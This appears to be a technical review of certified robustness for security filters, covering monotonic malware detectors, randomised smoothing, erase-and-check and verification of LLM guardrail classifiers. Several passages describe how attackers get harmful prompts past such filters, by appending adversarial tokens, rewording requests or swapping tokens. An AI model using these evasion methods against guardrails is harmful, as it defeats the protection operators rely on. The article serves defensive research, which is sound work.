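The next table gives the miss rate followed by the false positive rate on the three test sets. The full datasets contain 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links posted on Twitter.

| Proved property | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary XGBoost) | 0% / 0.3% | 13.0% / 2.3% | 1.0% / 1.5% |
| Monotonicity | 0% / 0.3% | 16.8% / 3.2% | 3.7% / 3.5% |
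| Stability | 0% / 0.3% | 14.0% / 2.1% | 7.1% / 3.3% |
| High confidence | 0% / 0.3% | 13.9% / 2.6% | 2.4% / 5.4% |
| Redundancy | not specified | 14.5% / 3.2% | not specified |
| Small neighbourhood | 0% / 0.3% | 16.1% / 2.5% | 2.9% / 2.8% |
| All specified properties together | 0% / 3.2% | 18.4% / 2.4% | not reported |

Chen and colleagues call the losses moderate, which is fair in percentage points, but an operator might disagree. Compared with ordinary classifiers, the stable classifier misses seven times as many spam links, and the cryptojacking classifier with all four properties raises ten times as many false alarms.

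The training method also affects how much spam a classifier misses. XGBoost's built-in monotonic trees missed 13.3% of spam accounts, almost as few as the ordinary trees, while a linear model with non-negative weights missed 29.9%. Chen and colleagues' method misses more than the built-in trees when enforcing monotonicity, but it can enforce properties that those trees can't. It also lets a classifier make some use of low-cost features, which attackers can fake. On spam links, the high-confidence classifier caught 97.6%, whereas trees trained without any low-cost features caught 79.9%.

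Three of the same researchers had earlier studied malicious PDFs in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019). A PDF file is a tree of objects, so they defined a distance between trees and used it to limit the attacker's changes. Their best model was provably correct under the permitted insertions for 99.68% of test samples, and under the permitted deletions for 85.28%. These certificates are local, meaning that each covers only permitted changes to one particular sample. The model's ordinary accuracy was 99.74%, with a false positive rate of 0.56%.

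### Lowering the price of monotonicity

Herzog and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to make an Android malware detector monotonic. Simple neural networks, like linear models, begin by adding up contributions from all of an app's features, which lets harmless features cancel suspicious ones. The new detector, MalSets, takes maximums instead. An unrestricted network turns each feature s into a list of numbers φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, and for an app with feature set S the detector keeps only the largest value in each position:

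r_j(S) = max φ_j(s) over all s in S.

Adding features to S can't lower a maximum. The final score is a weighted sum of the r_j with non-negative weights, so by the linear proof above, it can't decrease either.

The researchers trained MalSets on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating it each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 fragments of benign code to each malicious app. The attack hid 96.5% of the malware that the model would otherwise have detected when its final weights were unconstrained. No attack succeeded once the constraint was applied, which is consistent with the proof.

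F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 48.1 to 38.4 as a result. That 20% loss compares with 37% for monotonic trees of the kind Incer and colleagues used. The best of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison reached 43.6. MalSets lost less than the monotonic trees partly because it reads features as text and can therefore use ones that never appeared in training. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, 32% of malware was like the ransomware in the first table, which a monotonic detector can't flag without also flagging some harmless app. Reading every feature reduced that share to 3%.

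Retraining narrows the advantage of having a proof. When the attacker modified every malicious app and the modified apps also entered the monthly updates, the unconstrained version scored 36.7, or 30.3 if the attacker pushed the apps further past the threshold. MalSets scored 38.4 in both cases, about two and eight points higher. Without an attack, MalSets scored about ten points lower than the unconstrained version.

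Other research certifies malware detectors by randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many altered copies of an input. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies this method to malware that rewrites its own code. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) object in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that such certificates usually cover only small changes. A malware author can make a file as large and unusual as they like, provided it still runs.

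### From the feature vector back to the file

The proofs of monotonicity apply to feature vectors, but attackers change files, so the feature extractor has to be monotonic as well as the classifier f. Gimenez and colleagues express this using φ(P) for the features of a program P. If every permitted change from P to P′ gives φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and f is monotonic, then f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), and a blocked file stays blocked.

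Many common features fail this requirement. For example, a feature might measure the share of a file's bytes that are zeros. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, adding 1,000 nonzero bytes removes nothing but lowers the feature from 10% to 5%.

Gimenez and colleagues measured the effect with EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs that includes such shares. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples for each model. At least one attack succeeded on 28.5% of samples against a monotonic neural network and on 18% against an ordinary one, so making the classifier monotonic without fixing the features left it easier to evade in this test.

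They then chose 40 features whose values are hard for an attacker to reduce without the source code. No attack succeeded against the monotonic network on these features, but its AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one) was only 69.0%. An ordinary network on the same features also resisted every attack, with an AUC of 89.9%, but it has no proof. An operator who wants a proof would have to accept an AUC about 21 points lower.

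Conversely, any detector that resists all the permitted changes can be rewritten as a monotonic one. The rewritten detector's only feature is the original detector's verdict, with 1 for block and 0 for allow. No permitted change turns a 1 into a 0, so the feature is monotonic. (Gimenez and colleagues argue from scores, which requires slightly more than their definition of robustness provides, but the argument works with verdicts.) This result doesn't help in finding such a detector, because the construction starts from one that already resists the changes.

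The proof also depends on a complete list of what the attacker can do. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation, though they acknowledge that both are feasible. If an attacker rewrites a program so that the extractor misses a suspicious function call, a feature disappears and the theorem no longer applies. Substitution causes the same problem, since replacing one Windows function with an equivalent one lowers one count and raises another.

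Gimenez and colleagues also built a system that learns how to combine such features from 1,033 examples of attacks, for instance by adding the two counts. With this system, 96.0% of EMBER samples resisted every attack, compared with 71.5% for the monotonic network. The learned combinations come with a guarantee only if the training examples cover the effect of every permitted change.

Even a complete list wouldn't ensure that the filter catches unmodified malware. A classifier that gives every file the same low score has all five of Chen and colleagues' properties and blocks nothing. Detection still has to be measured, and the measurements go out of date. One of Incer and colleagues' classifiers, trained on data up to March 2013, caught 57% of malware at first but only 44% in a test set from June 2014. Its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%, even though it was still monotonic. An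 attacker can also avoid the guarantee by starting from malware that the filter already misses.

### Looking for an equivalent in language

Malicious code can still run after a program is padded, but adding text to a message can change what the rest means. If someone quotes a scam email and adds "do not reply to messages like this", the result is a warning that contains every word of the scam. A filter monotonic in words would have to score the warning at least as high as the scam.

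A classifier could instead score each passage separately and take the highest score, as MalSets does with features. Padding a document with harmless passages would then never lower its score. However, an attacker could still reword the harmful passage or spread it over several others, and long documents would set off more false alarms. If each passage has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the passages are independent, a harmless document of 500 passages has a 39% chance of being blocked.

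Certificates for text usually cover only attackers who change a limited number of words or word-pieces. Which property of language could play the role for text filters that monotonicity plays for malware filters is still an open question. The property would have to hold when a message is reworded, and a filter based on it would still have to let people quote scams when warning each other about them.

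## Text filters with certificates: randomised smoothing and erase-and-check

Existing certificates for text filters cover countable edits, such as adding up to twenty tokens to a message or replacing up to five of its words. Many adapt randomised smoothing, a method first developed for images.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier into one that provably resists such changes up to a certain size. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

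Take a filter with two answers, block and allow. Suppose the original classifier blocks at least a share p of all possible noisy copies of an input x, where p is more than one half. The majority vote then blocks every input within a distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. R is called the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

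The proof covers the worst classifier consistent with p. If an attacker moves x by a distance s, the noisy copies of the new image still overlap with those of the old one, which limits how far the share that the classifier blocks can fall. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the share falls furthest, to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), when the boundary between block and allow is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, a change of size 1.0 lowers the share from 99% to 63% at worst, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can flip. The proof needs no assumptions about the classifier, so it also works for networks too large to analyse directly.

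Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence bound for p. At their confidence level of 99.9%, about 99,100 of the copies must agree to support a lower bound of 0.99. For each input, there is therefore up to a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius that is too large. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 3.8σ.

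Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies out to at least that radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The same classifiers' ordinary accuracy was 67%, 57% and 44%. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or a thousand of them by about 3% of the range each.

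Certifying one image took 110 seconds. A deployed filter can skip the certificate and take a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image, which took 0.15 seconds, but 12% of ordinary images then produced no clear winner. A security filter would have to block those images, because an attacker can create close votes.

### Distances between texts

A pixel's brightness can change by a small numerical amount, but a word cannot. Texts also differ in length, and inserting one word at the start shifts every later word by one position. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) consider the usual numerical distances fundamentally incompatible with such data.

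One substitute is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It is easy to compute but is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. Deleting one word from "the meeting is not cancelled" reverses its meaning. "We're still getting together as planned" means much the same as the original sentence but shares no words with it. A certificate that covers one edit includes the reversal, but it would have to cover almost every text of similar length to include the rewording.

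Another substitute is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its input. Noise and radii are well defined for embeddings, but most points near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any text. Embeddings can also be far apart for sentences that mean the same and close together for sentences that don't. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap and proposes ways to measure it. Certificates over a model's internal activations have a similar gap.

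### Undoing an addition by erasing it

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for a distance by restricting the attack. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt that a filter would catch and adds text that makes the filter miss it. Automated tools could already generate such text in 2023, often as gibberish.

The erase-and-check defence wraps around an existing base filter. In its simplest form, it runs the base filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token (a word-piece), then without its last two, and so on, up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the base filter flags any of these versions.

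To prove the guarantee, let P be a harmful prompt that the base filter flags, and suppose the attacker appends k tokens, where k is at most d. One of the versions that erase-and-check tests has the last k tokens removed, which leaves P. The base filter flags P, so erase-and-check blocks the attacker's prompt, whatever the added tokens are. For additions of twenty tokens, 21 checks cover all of the roughly 10^94 possibilities.

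The certified accuracy therefore equals the base filter's ordinary accuracy on harmful prompts, so it can be measured without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two base filters, both now old. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to judge prompts, flagged 92% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 held-out test prompts.

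The gain over an unprotected filter was large. When an automated attack added twenty tokens to the harmful test prompts, the DistilBERT filter on its own caught none of them. With erase-and-check around it, the same filter provably catches every test prompt under any addition of that length. (This proof is about those 120 prompts. For new prompts from the same source, the rule of three supports only a miss rate below 2.5%.)

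A majority vote over the same versions would give a weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove that it could not certify an addition longer than half of d, because too many versions would still contain part of the addition. Blocking a prompt when any one version is flagged makes it easy to get a harmless prompt blocked, but an attacker has no reason to do that.

### One flag among many versions

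Kumar and colleagues also extend the proof to additions elsewhere in the prompt, which takes many more checks. The table gives the number of versions to check for a 40-token input when up to 20 of its tokens may have been added. The last column assumes the base filter has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless input.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check | Chance of a false positive |
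|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 2% |
| In one block anywhere | 611 | 46% |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion | practically 100% |

Errors on similar versions of one prompt are not really independent, and the measured rates look much better than those in the table. With DistilBERT and one block anywhere in the prompt, erase-and-check wrongly blocked two of 120 safe prompts, and this number didn't change as the limit rose from 10 tokens to 30. But the safe prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt has 95 erased versions at a limit of 10 and 105 at a limit of 30, so raising the limit hardly made the test harder. A 1,000-token document would have nearly 20,000 versions at a limit of 20.

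Training also explains some of the good result, since Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts labelled as harmless. Llama 2, which had no such training, lost accuracy on safe prompts faster as the limit rose, and the researchers tested it only up to 12 tokens.

Some false positives follow from the proof. Suppose the base filter flags "explain how to pick a lock". Erase-and-check must then also block "explain how to pick a lock in this video game", because erasing the last four words leaves the flagged prompt. A monotonic malware filter has to block some harmless programs for the same reason.

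Erase-and-check also becomes slow as the limit on added tokens rises. With DistilBERT as the filter and additions scattered through the prompt, checking a short prompt took 0.3 seconds at a limit of two tokens, 4.6 seconds at four and 28 seconds at six. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster variant for additions at the end of the prompt, which checks a random 30% of the erased versions. It caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts but has no formal guarantee. The attack in that test targeted only the base filter, so an attack adapted to the variant might succeed more often.

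### Later certificates for text

Huang and colleagues adapt randomised smoothing to text by deleting tokens at random instead of adding noise. Suppose a filter deletes each token with 90% probability, and its base classifier flags 98% of the fragments left from a harmful text. If an attacker inserts r tokens, the filter deletes all of them with probability 0.9^r, leaving a random fragment of the original text. The classifier therefore flags at least 0.98 × 0.9^r of the new fragments, which is more than half for up to six insertions.

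Similar reasoning applies to deletions and replacements. As with images, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The drawback is that the classifier has to recognise harmful text from about a tenth of its words. If the filter deleted only half the tokens, the same calculation would not certify even one insertion.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel varies the deletion rate with length. In tests on four language tasks, the median number of texts that a certificate covered was up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. For a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that increase amounts to about five extra edits, because allowing one more edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

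Other certificates cover only replacements. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies robustness to a limited number of changed words, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) does the same for changed tokens in the part of a prompt that carries the request. The latter's method is called Certified Semantic Smoothing, but its certificate depends on how many tokens change, not on what they mean.

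*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies the vote to the language model itself. It randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt, gets a response to each, and follows the majority. If each altered copy independently has an 80% chance of defeating an attack, a majority of 11 copies has a 98.8% chance. But the 80% depends on the attack. The proof assumes that the attack always fails once a certain number of characters in the added text have changed, and an attacker need not use text that fragile.

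*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a curve fitted to the observed success rates of known attacks. The figures are more believable for those attacks, but according to the paper, the curve may not hold for untested combinations. Because such a certificate depends partly on measurement, an adaptive attacker can invalidate it by finding an attack that doesn't follow the curve.

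### A detector whose uncertainty stays bounded

Another proposal certifies small shifts in embeddings. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies classifiers that read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. If u_t is the embedding of token t, the summary x_t is

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t,

where A and B are tables of learned weights. The final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the summary and the last embedding.

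The attacker may shift every number in every embedding by up to δ. Write r_t for the largest shift that this can cause in any number of the summary. Then

r_t ≤ a·r_{t−1} + b·δ,

where a is the largest row sum of A, ignoring minus signs, and b is the same for B. If a is below 1, each step shrinks the old uncertainty before adding more, and r_t never exceeds bδ/(1 − a), however long the text is. This is the contraction condition. A decision is certified if every score that the attacker could reach lies on the same side of the threshold.

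Thapliyal trained a small toxic-comment classifier with a penalty on values of a above 1, which reduced a from 1.091 to 0.999. After 64 tokens, the bound on the accumulated uncertainty is about 62 times a single token's contribution, compared with about 2,900 times without the penalty. The share of correctly classified comments with a certificate rose from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001 and from 0.3% to 26% at δ = 0.001. Both shifts are tiny, and the smaller is well below the average shift from a single typing error, so the 59% is little evidence of robustness to changes a person could make to a comment.

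Thapliyal also calls the contraction condition necessary, which seems too strong. Suppose A is a two-by-two matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the top right corner. Its largest row sum is 2, but applying A twice gives zero, so old uncertainty disappears after two steps.

The proof covers only the small linear classifier. Thapliyal's jailbreak detector uses the same penalty in a more complicated model, without a certificate. It caught 517 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, but at its default threshold it also flagged 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. With a higher threshold, it flagged only 1% of them and still caught 99% of a fixed set of attacks. But an adaptive attacker who could see only the detector's scores got 28 of 30 direct requests past it by replacing individual tokens, and one with access to its weights got all 30 past it. Neither got past the detector with requests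 wrapped in a role-play or similar template.

A plain logistic regression on the average of a prompt's embeddings caught all 520 AdvBench prompts. Linear classifiers like this one are among the easiest to certify, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If no number in any embedding shifts by more than δ, neither does any number in their average, so the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This contradicts Thapliyal's argument that the more complicated approach is still worthwhile because such a simple classifier can't provide a certificate. The difficulty for both detectors is relating δ to changes in the text.

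### Rewording

These certificates guarantee that certain changes to a prompt won't overturn a correct decision, so they don't help when the base filter misclassifies the original prompt. With Llama 2 as the base filter, erase-and-check's guarantee covers 92% of the AdvBench prompts and leaves out the other 8%. That figure is specific to AdvBench, whose prompts mostly state their purpose openly. An attacker can reword a request until the base filter misses it, and then doesn't need to add any adversarial text. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited erase-and-check on fluent prompts in which no removable passage carried the attack, and found that erasing more tokens did not change the attack success rate.

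Kumar and colleagues suggest extending their certificate to changes in the harmful prompt itself. This is much harder than covering additions. If an attacker appends twenty tokens, a filter can undo the attack by deleting the last twenty, whatever they are. To undo a rewording, the filter would have to identify which of many possible requests the attacker started from.

A more direct approach is to list the permitted changes. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses two finite lists for each text, one of edits that should preserve its meaning, such as synonyms and switches between active and passive voice, and one of edits that should change it, such as negations and different quantities. The model's embedding should move less under every edit on the first list than under any edit on the second. The second list is needed because a model that gave every text the same embedding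 would be perfectly stable but useless. Once the lists are fixed, checking this condition takes only simple arithmetic.

Checking every combination of listed synonyms soon becomes impractical as the lists grow. If each word in a 20-word request has five acceptable forms, there are about 95 trillion versions, and checking them at a millisecond each would take 3,000 years. Some methods can certify all the combinations without trying each one, but the attacker doesn't have to choose from the list, and these methods don't cover a request rewritten from scratch.

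A useful certificate would need a set of changes that includes such rewrites, excludes changes of meaning, and has enough structure for a proof to cover all of it in a reasonable time. Synonym lists and edit distances have that structure, but neither comes close to matching the set of texts that express the same request.

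## Verifying the last layer of a guardrail classifier

A guardrail classifier built on a language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called activations, and computes its score from them. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. Kezins and colleagues therefore define a region around the activations of known harmful prompts and check whether every point in it scores above the threshold. This avoids having to list every way of wording a request.

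### From a prompt to a point

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. The classifiers in this study score a prompt from the list belonging to one token, the first in BERT and the last in GPT-2 and Llama. Write h for that list as it enters the final layer, and d for its length. The final layer computes

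z = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b

and converts it to a score f(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1. This conversion is the sigmoid function. A larger z always gives a higher score, so f(h) > t exactly when z > ln(t/(1 − t)).

The proof covers only this final layer and takes the activations as given. To define the region, the researchers run known harmful prompts through the classifier and record the lowest value l_i and the highest value u_i of each activation. These limits form a d-dimensional box that contains the activations of every one of those prompts.

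### One corner decides the whole box

Only one of the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional box needs checking. Each term w_i h_i depends on a single activation, and the activations vary independently within the box. The term is smallest at h_i = l_i if w_i ≥ 0 and at h_i = u_i if w_i < 0. Choosing the minimizing value for every activation gives a corner h*, and z(h) ≥ z(h*) for every h in the box. The sigmoid is increasing, so f(h) ≥ f(h*) as well.

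If f(h*) > t, the classifier blocks every point in the box. Otherwise, h* is a counterexample. The check is therefore exact and takes only d multiplications.

In an invented example, a classifier has two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1. Three known harmful prompts have activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), so the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first activation and from 0 to 2 in the second.

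| Corner | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| (3, 0) | 5 | 0.99 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |

The lowest score in the box is 0.27, at the corner with the lowest first activation and the highest second one. Because this is above t = 0.25, the whole box is certified at that threshold. At t = 0.5, the box fails, even though all three known prompts score at least 0.73.

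The failing corner is far from the diagonal line on which the three prompts lie. Kezins and colleagues reduce this empty space by rotating the box to follow the main directions of the data. They rotate the weights with it so that no score changes. In the example, the rotated box shrinks to the line segment from (1, 0) to (3, 2). Its lowest score is 0.73, so it passes at t = 0.5. They also try several smaller boxes, each around a cluster of similar activations.

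### Replacing the box with a distribution

Their other method fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions, to the harmful activations. Component c has a weight a_c, a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix V_c, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so each component gives z a bell curve with

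mean m_c = w·μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀV_c w.

The probability that a point drawn from the mixture scores above t is then

P = Σ a_c [1 − Φ((ln(t/(1 − t)) − m_c)/s_c)],

where the sum runs over the K components and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is the certified mass.

Suppose the harmful activations in the two-dimensional example follow one component with mean (2, 1), variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Then z has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, so the probability of a score above 0.5 is Φ(2/√3), or about 88%. Ignoring the covariance would raise the variance to 5 and lower the probability to 81%. Kezins and colleagues had to ignore covariances for Llama because 10,000 points are too few to estimate them reliably in so many dimensions.

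### Results for three classifiers

The researchers trained three classifiers on the safety dataset AEGIS 2.0. They started from two small language models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), and from Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. They built the harmful regions from 10,000 harmful records in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. They did not test any deployed guardrail, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

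Each classifier has two thresholds, set on 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen records. The ordinary threshold maximises the gap between the share of harmful records blocked and the share of harmless ones blocked. The cautious threshold, which the paper calls pessimistic, is the lowest score among the 100 harmful records. The counts of blocked records below follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

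| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| **Ordinary threshold** | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful records blocked, of 100 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Harmless records blocked, of 100 | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Certified mass | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| **Cautious threshold** | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmful records blocked, of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless records blocked, of 100 | 59 | 83 | 3 |
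| Certified mass | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| **Lowest score among the 10,000** | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The single box failed for every classifier at both thresholds, and so did every set of smaller boxes. The paper gives only one result per set, so at least one box in each set contains a point that the classifier would allow, but the other boxes may not.

GPT-2 has the lowest AUC but the largest certified mass at the ordinary threshold. This can happen because the mixture describes only harmful prompts, so blocking harmless ones does not lower the certified mass. A classifier that gave every prompt the same score, just above the threshold, would have a certified mass of 100% and an AUC of 0.5. At the cautious threshold, BERT has a certified mass of 100% but a false positive rate of 59% on the evaluation records.

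### Why the single box was certain to fail

The single-box result follows from the last row of the table, without any verification. By construction, the box contains the activations of all 10,000 harmful records, and each classifier scores at least one of them below both its thresholds. Two of the low-scoring examples contain lists of stereotypes about women and about Chinese people. These are real misses, but the researchers found them by running the classifiers on the records.

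The smaller boxes' failure was less predictable, because the clustering method can discard isolated points as noise, and those points might have included the low-scoring records.

Kezins and colleagues argue that the known misses show the failures are not just a product of oversized boxes. That is true of the single box, but it would probably have failed even if the classifier had caught all 10,000 records. Suppose that 768 activations, the number in the smallest GPT-2, are independent and normally distributed, and contribute equally to z. Across 10,000 records, each activation would range nearly four standard deviations either side of its average. The lowest-scoring record would also be about four standard deviations below the average z, but the box's worst corner would be about 107 below it. The corner would be closer to the average if a few activations dominated the score, but it would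 still combine extremes that did not occur together in any record.

A tighter region would avoid these corners. The tightest convex region around the known points is their convex hull. But z is linear, so its lowest value over the hull is always at one of the known points. Verifying the hull would therefore give the same result as scoring the known prompts and taking the minimum. A box can add to that test only by covering space outside the hull, and nobody knows which parts of that space correspond to text.

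Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a failing point back into a prompt. Most points near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any prompt, and a failing point may be one of these.

A passing box would also be hard to interpret. *NLP Verification* gives the example of a region where a verified classifier always classifies sentences as questions about whether a chatbot is human. If an unrelated sentence falls in that region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. GPT-2's single box had a precision of only 56% on held-out records, so if it had passed, the certificate would have guaranteed false positives on the many harmless records it contained.

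Boxes can also leave out most new harmful prompts. Llama's single box, built from 9,900 harmful records, contained only 23% of another 100. Much of this shortfall arises because a record must fall within the box's range in every direction. If old and new records are exchangeable, a new one falls outside the range of the first 9,900 in any given direction with probability 2/9,901. Llama's activations have 4,096 directions, and if these were independent, a new record would fall within range in all of them only 44% of the time. For GPT-2, which has 768 directions, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the measured 83%.

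### What the mixture percentages depend on

The cautious threshold accounts for only the 100 harmful records used to set it. If those were a random sample from the 10,000, each of the other 9,900 would have about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower than all 100, so on average about 98 would fall below the threshold.

BERT's mixture has a single component, so its certified mass depends only on the mean and standard deviation of z across the 10,000 records. The certified mass is 55% at a threshold of 0.48 and 100% at 0.13, which implies a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation below about 0.8. An average harmful record therefore scores close to 0.5, almost at the ordinary threshold. Changing the threshold has a large effect on any classifier whose harmful scores cluster near it, although Kezins and colleagues call BERT's guarantees "uniquely volatile".

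The 55% also conflicts with the evaluation, in which BERT blocked 86 of 100 harmful records at the same threshold. If the true share among the 10,000 were 55%, a random sample of 100 would almost never have 86 above the threshold. Llama has a similar discrepancy. Its certified mass is 80%, but all 100 of its harmful evaluation records scored at or above the threshold. Either those 100 records are not typical of the 10,000, or the fitted bell curves describe the scores poorly. Counting how many of the 10,000 score above each threshold would show which, without the need for a mixture. The paper reports the lowest scores but not this count.

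Even a well-fitted mixture gives only the probability that the classifier blocks a point drawn at random from the fitted distribution. This probability is a smoothed estimate of the catch rate on prompts like those in ToxiGen. Like any such rate, it doesn't account for an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately. Kezins and colleagues note that types of harm missing from the 10,000 records receive no certificate.

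### What a proof for the whole classifier would need

The corner check is still useful because it could complete a longer proof if another tool proved that every permitted rewording of a prompt ends up in a given box. It is exact, requires no change to the classifier, and is fast enough that all the training and verification in the study took about four hours of GPU time. An operator who retrains only the final layer or moves the threshold can recheck the same boxes almost instantly.

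That tool would have to follow a whole set of inputs through every layer of the transformer. Exact verification is NP-complete even for networks whose only nonlinear step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Known exact methods can therefore take exponential time. Faster methods compute a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, but the range may be too wide to prove anything.

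Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate how ranges widen. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be y₁ + y₂. The output equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A method that keeps only a separate range for each number after each layer gives y₁ and y₂ ranges of −2 to 2. It ignores that both depend on x₁ and x₂, so it gives the output a range of −4 to 4. Repeating the step from (x₁, x₂) to (y₁, y₂) 32 times, the number of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, would make the computed range 65,536 times as wide as the true one.

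Better methods express each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so that terms can still cancel. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, replacing some of these bounds with boxes moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one. But linear bounds need a lot of memory. Verifying a network with one very wide hidden layer took about 27 GB on a single GPU. Splitting the work between two GPUs halved the memory each needed, but in deeper networks that method had to use boxes for some bounds.

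Transformers are also harder to verify because of attention, the step in which each token draws on information from other tokens. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and no flat bound fits a product closely everywhere. If q and k each range from −1 to 1, a standard upper bound on qk is q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, this bound is 3 but the product is −1. The bound k − q + 1 is exact at that point but has the same error at q = −1 and k = 1.

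In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) blend the two bounds and adjust the blend for each product. On six-layer transformers, their method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. But the models were small sentiment classifiers, and each test changed the embedding of only one word. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

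Attention also uses softmax, which converts a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that if each score has a known range, the worst case for a weighted average is also at a corner of the box those ranges form. A hundred scores give about 10^30 corners, but after sorting, only about a hundred need checking. The paper also proves that no tighter bound is possible from the score ranges alone, so any improvement would have to use information about how the scores vary together, which the box discards. The tests used small image models.

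The 2026 results of an annual competition for neural network verifiers show that current tools are far from being able to verify a whole guardrail model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One set of problems uses vision transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and allows each pixel value to change by 1/255 of its range. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters. The competition also includes larger networks. One is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it isn't a transformer. Others have up to 68 million parameters, and some of these have transformer layers, but only five of their inputs can vary.

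Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

The competition includes one set of problems on text, which Arnaboldi, a co-author of the guardrail study, helped propose. In each problem, the task is to determine whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same label to every point in a box around the embeddings of many rewordings of one sentence. A much larger language model produces the embeddings, and the proof doesn't cover it. Extending the proof back to the text would require bounding that model as well.

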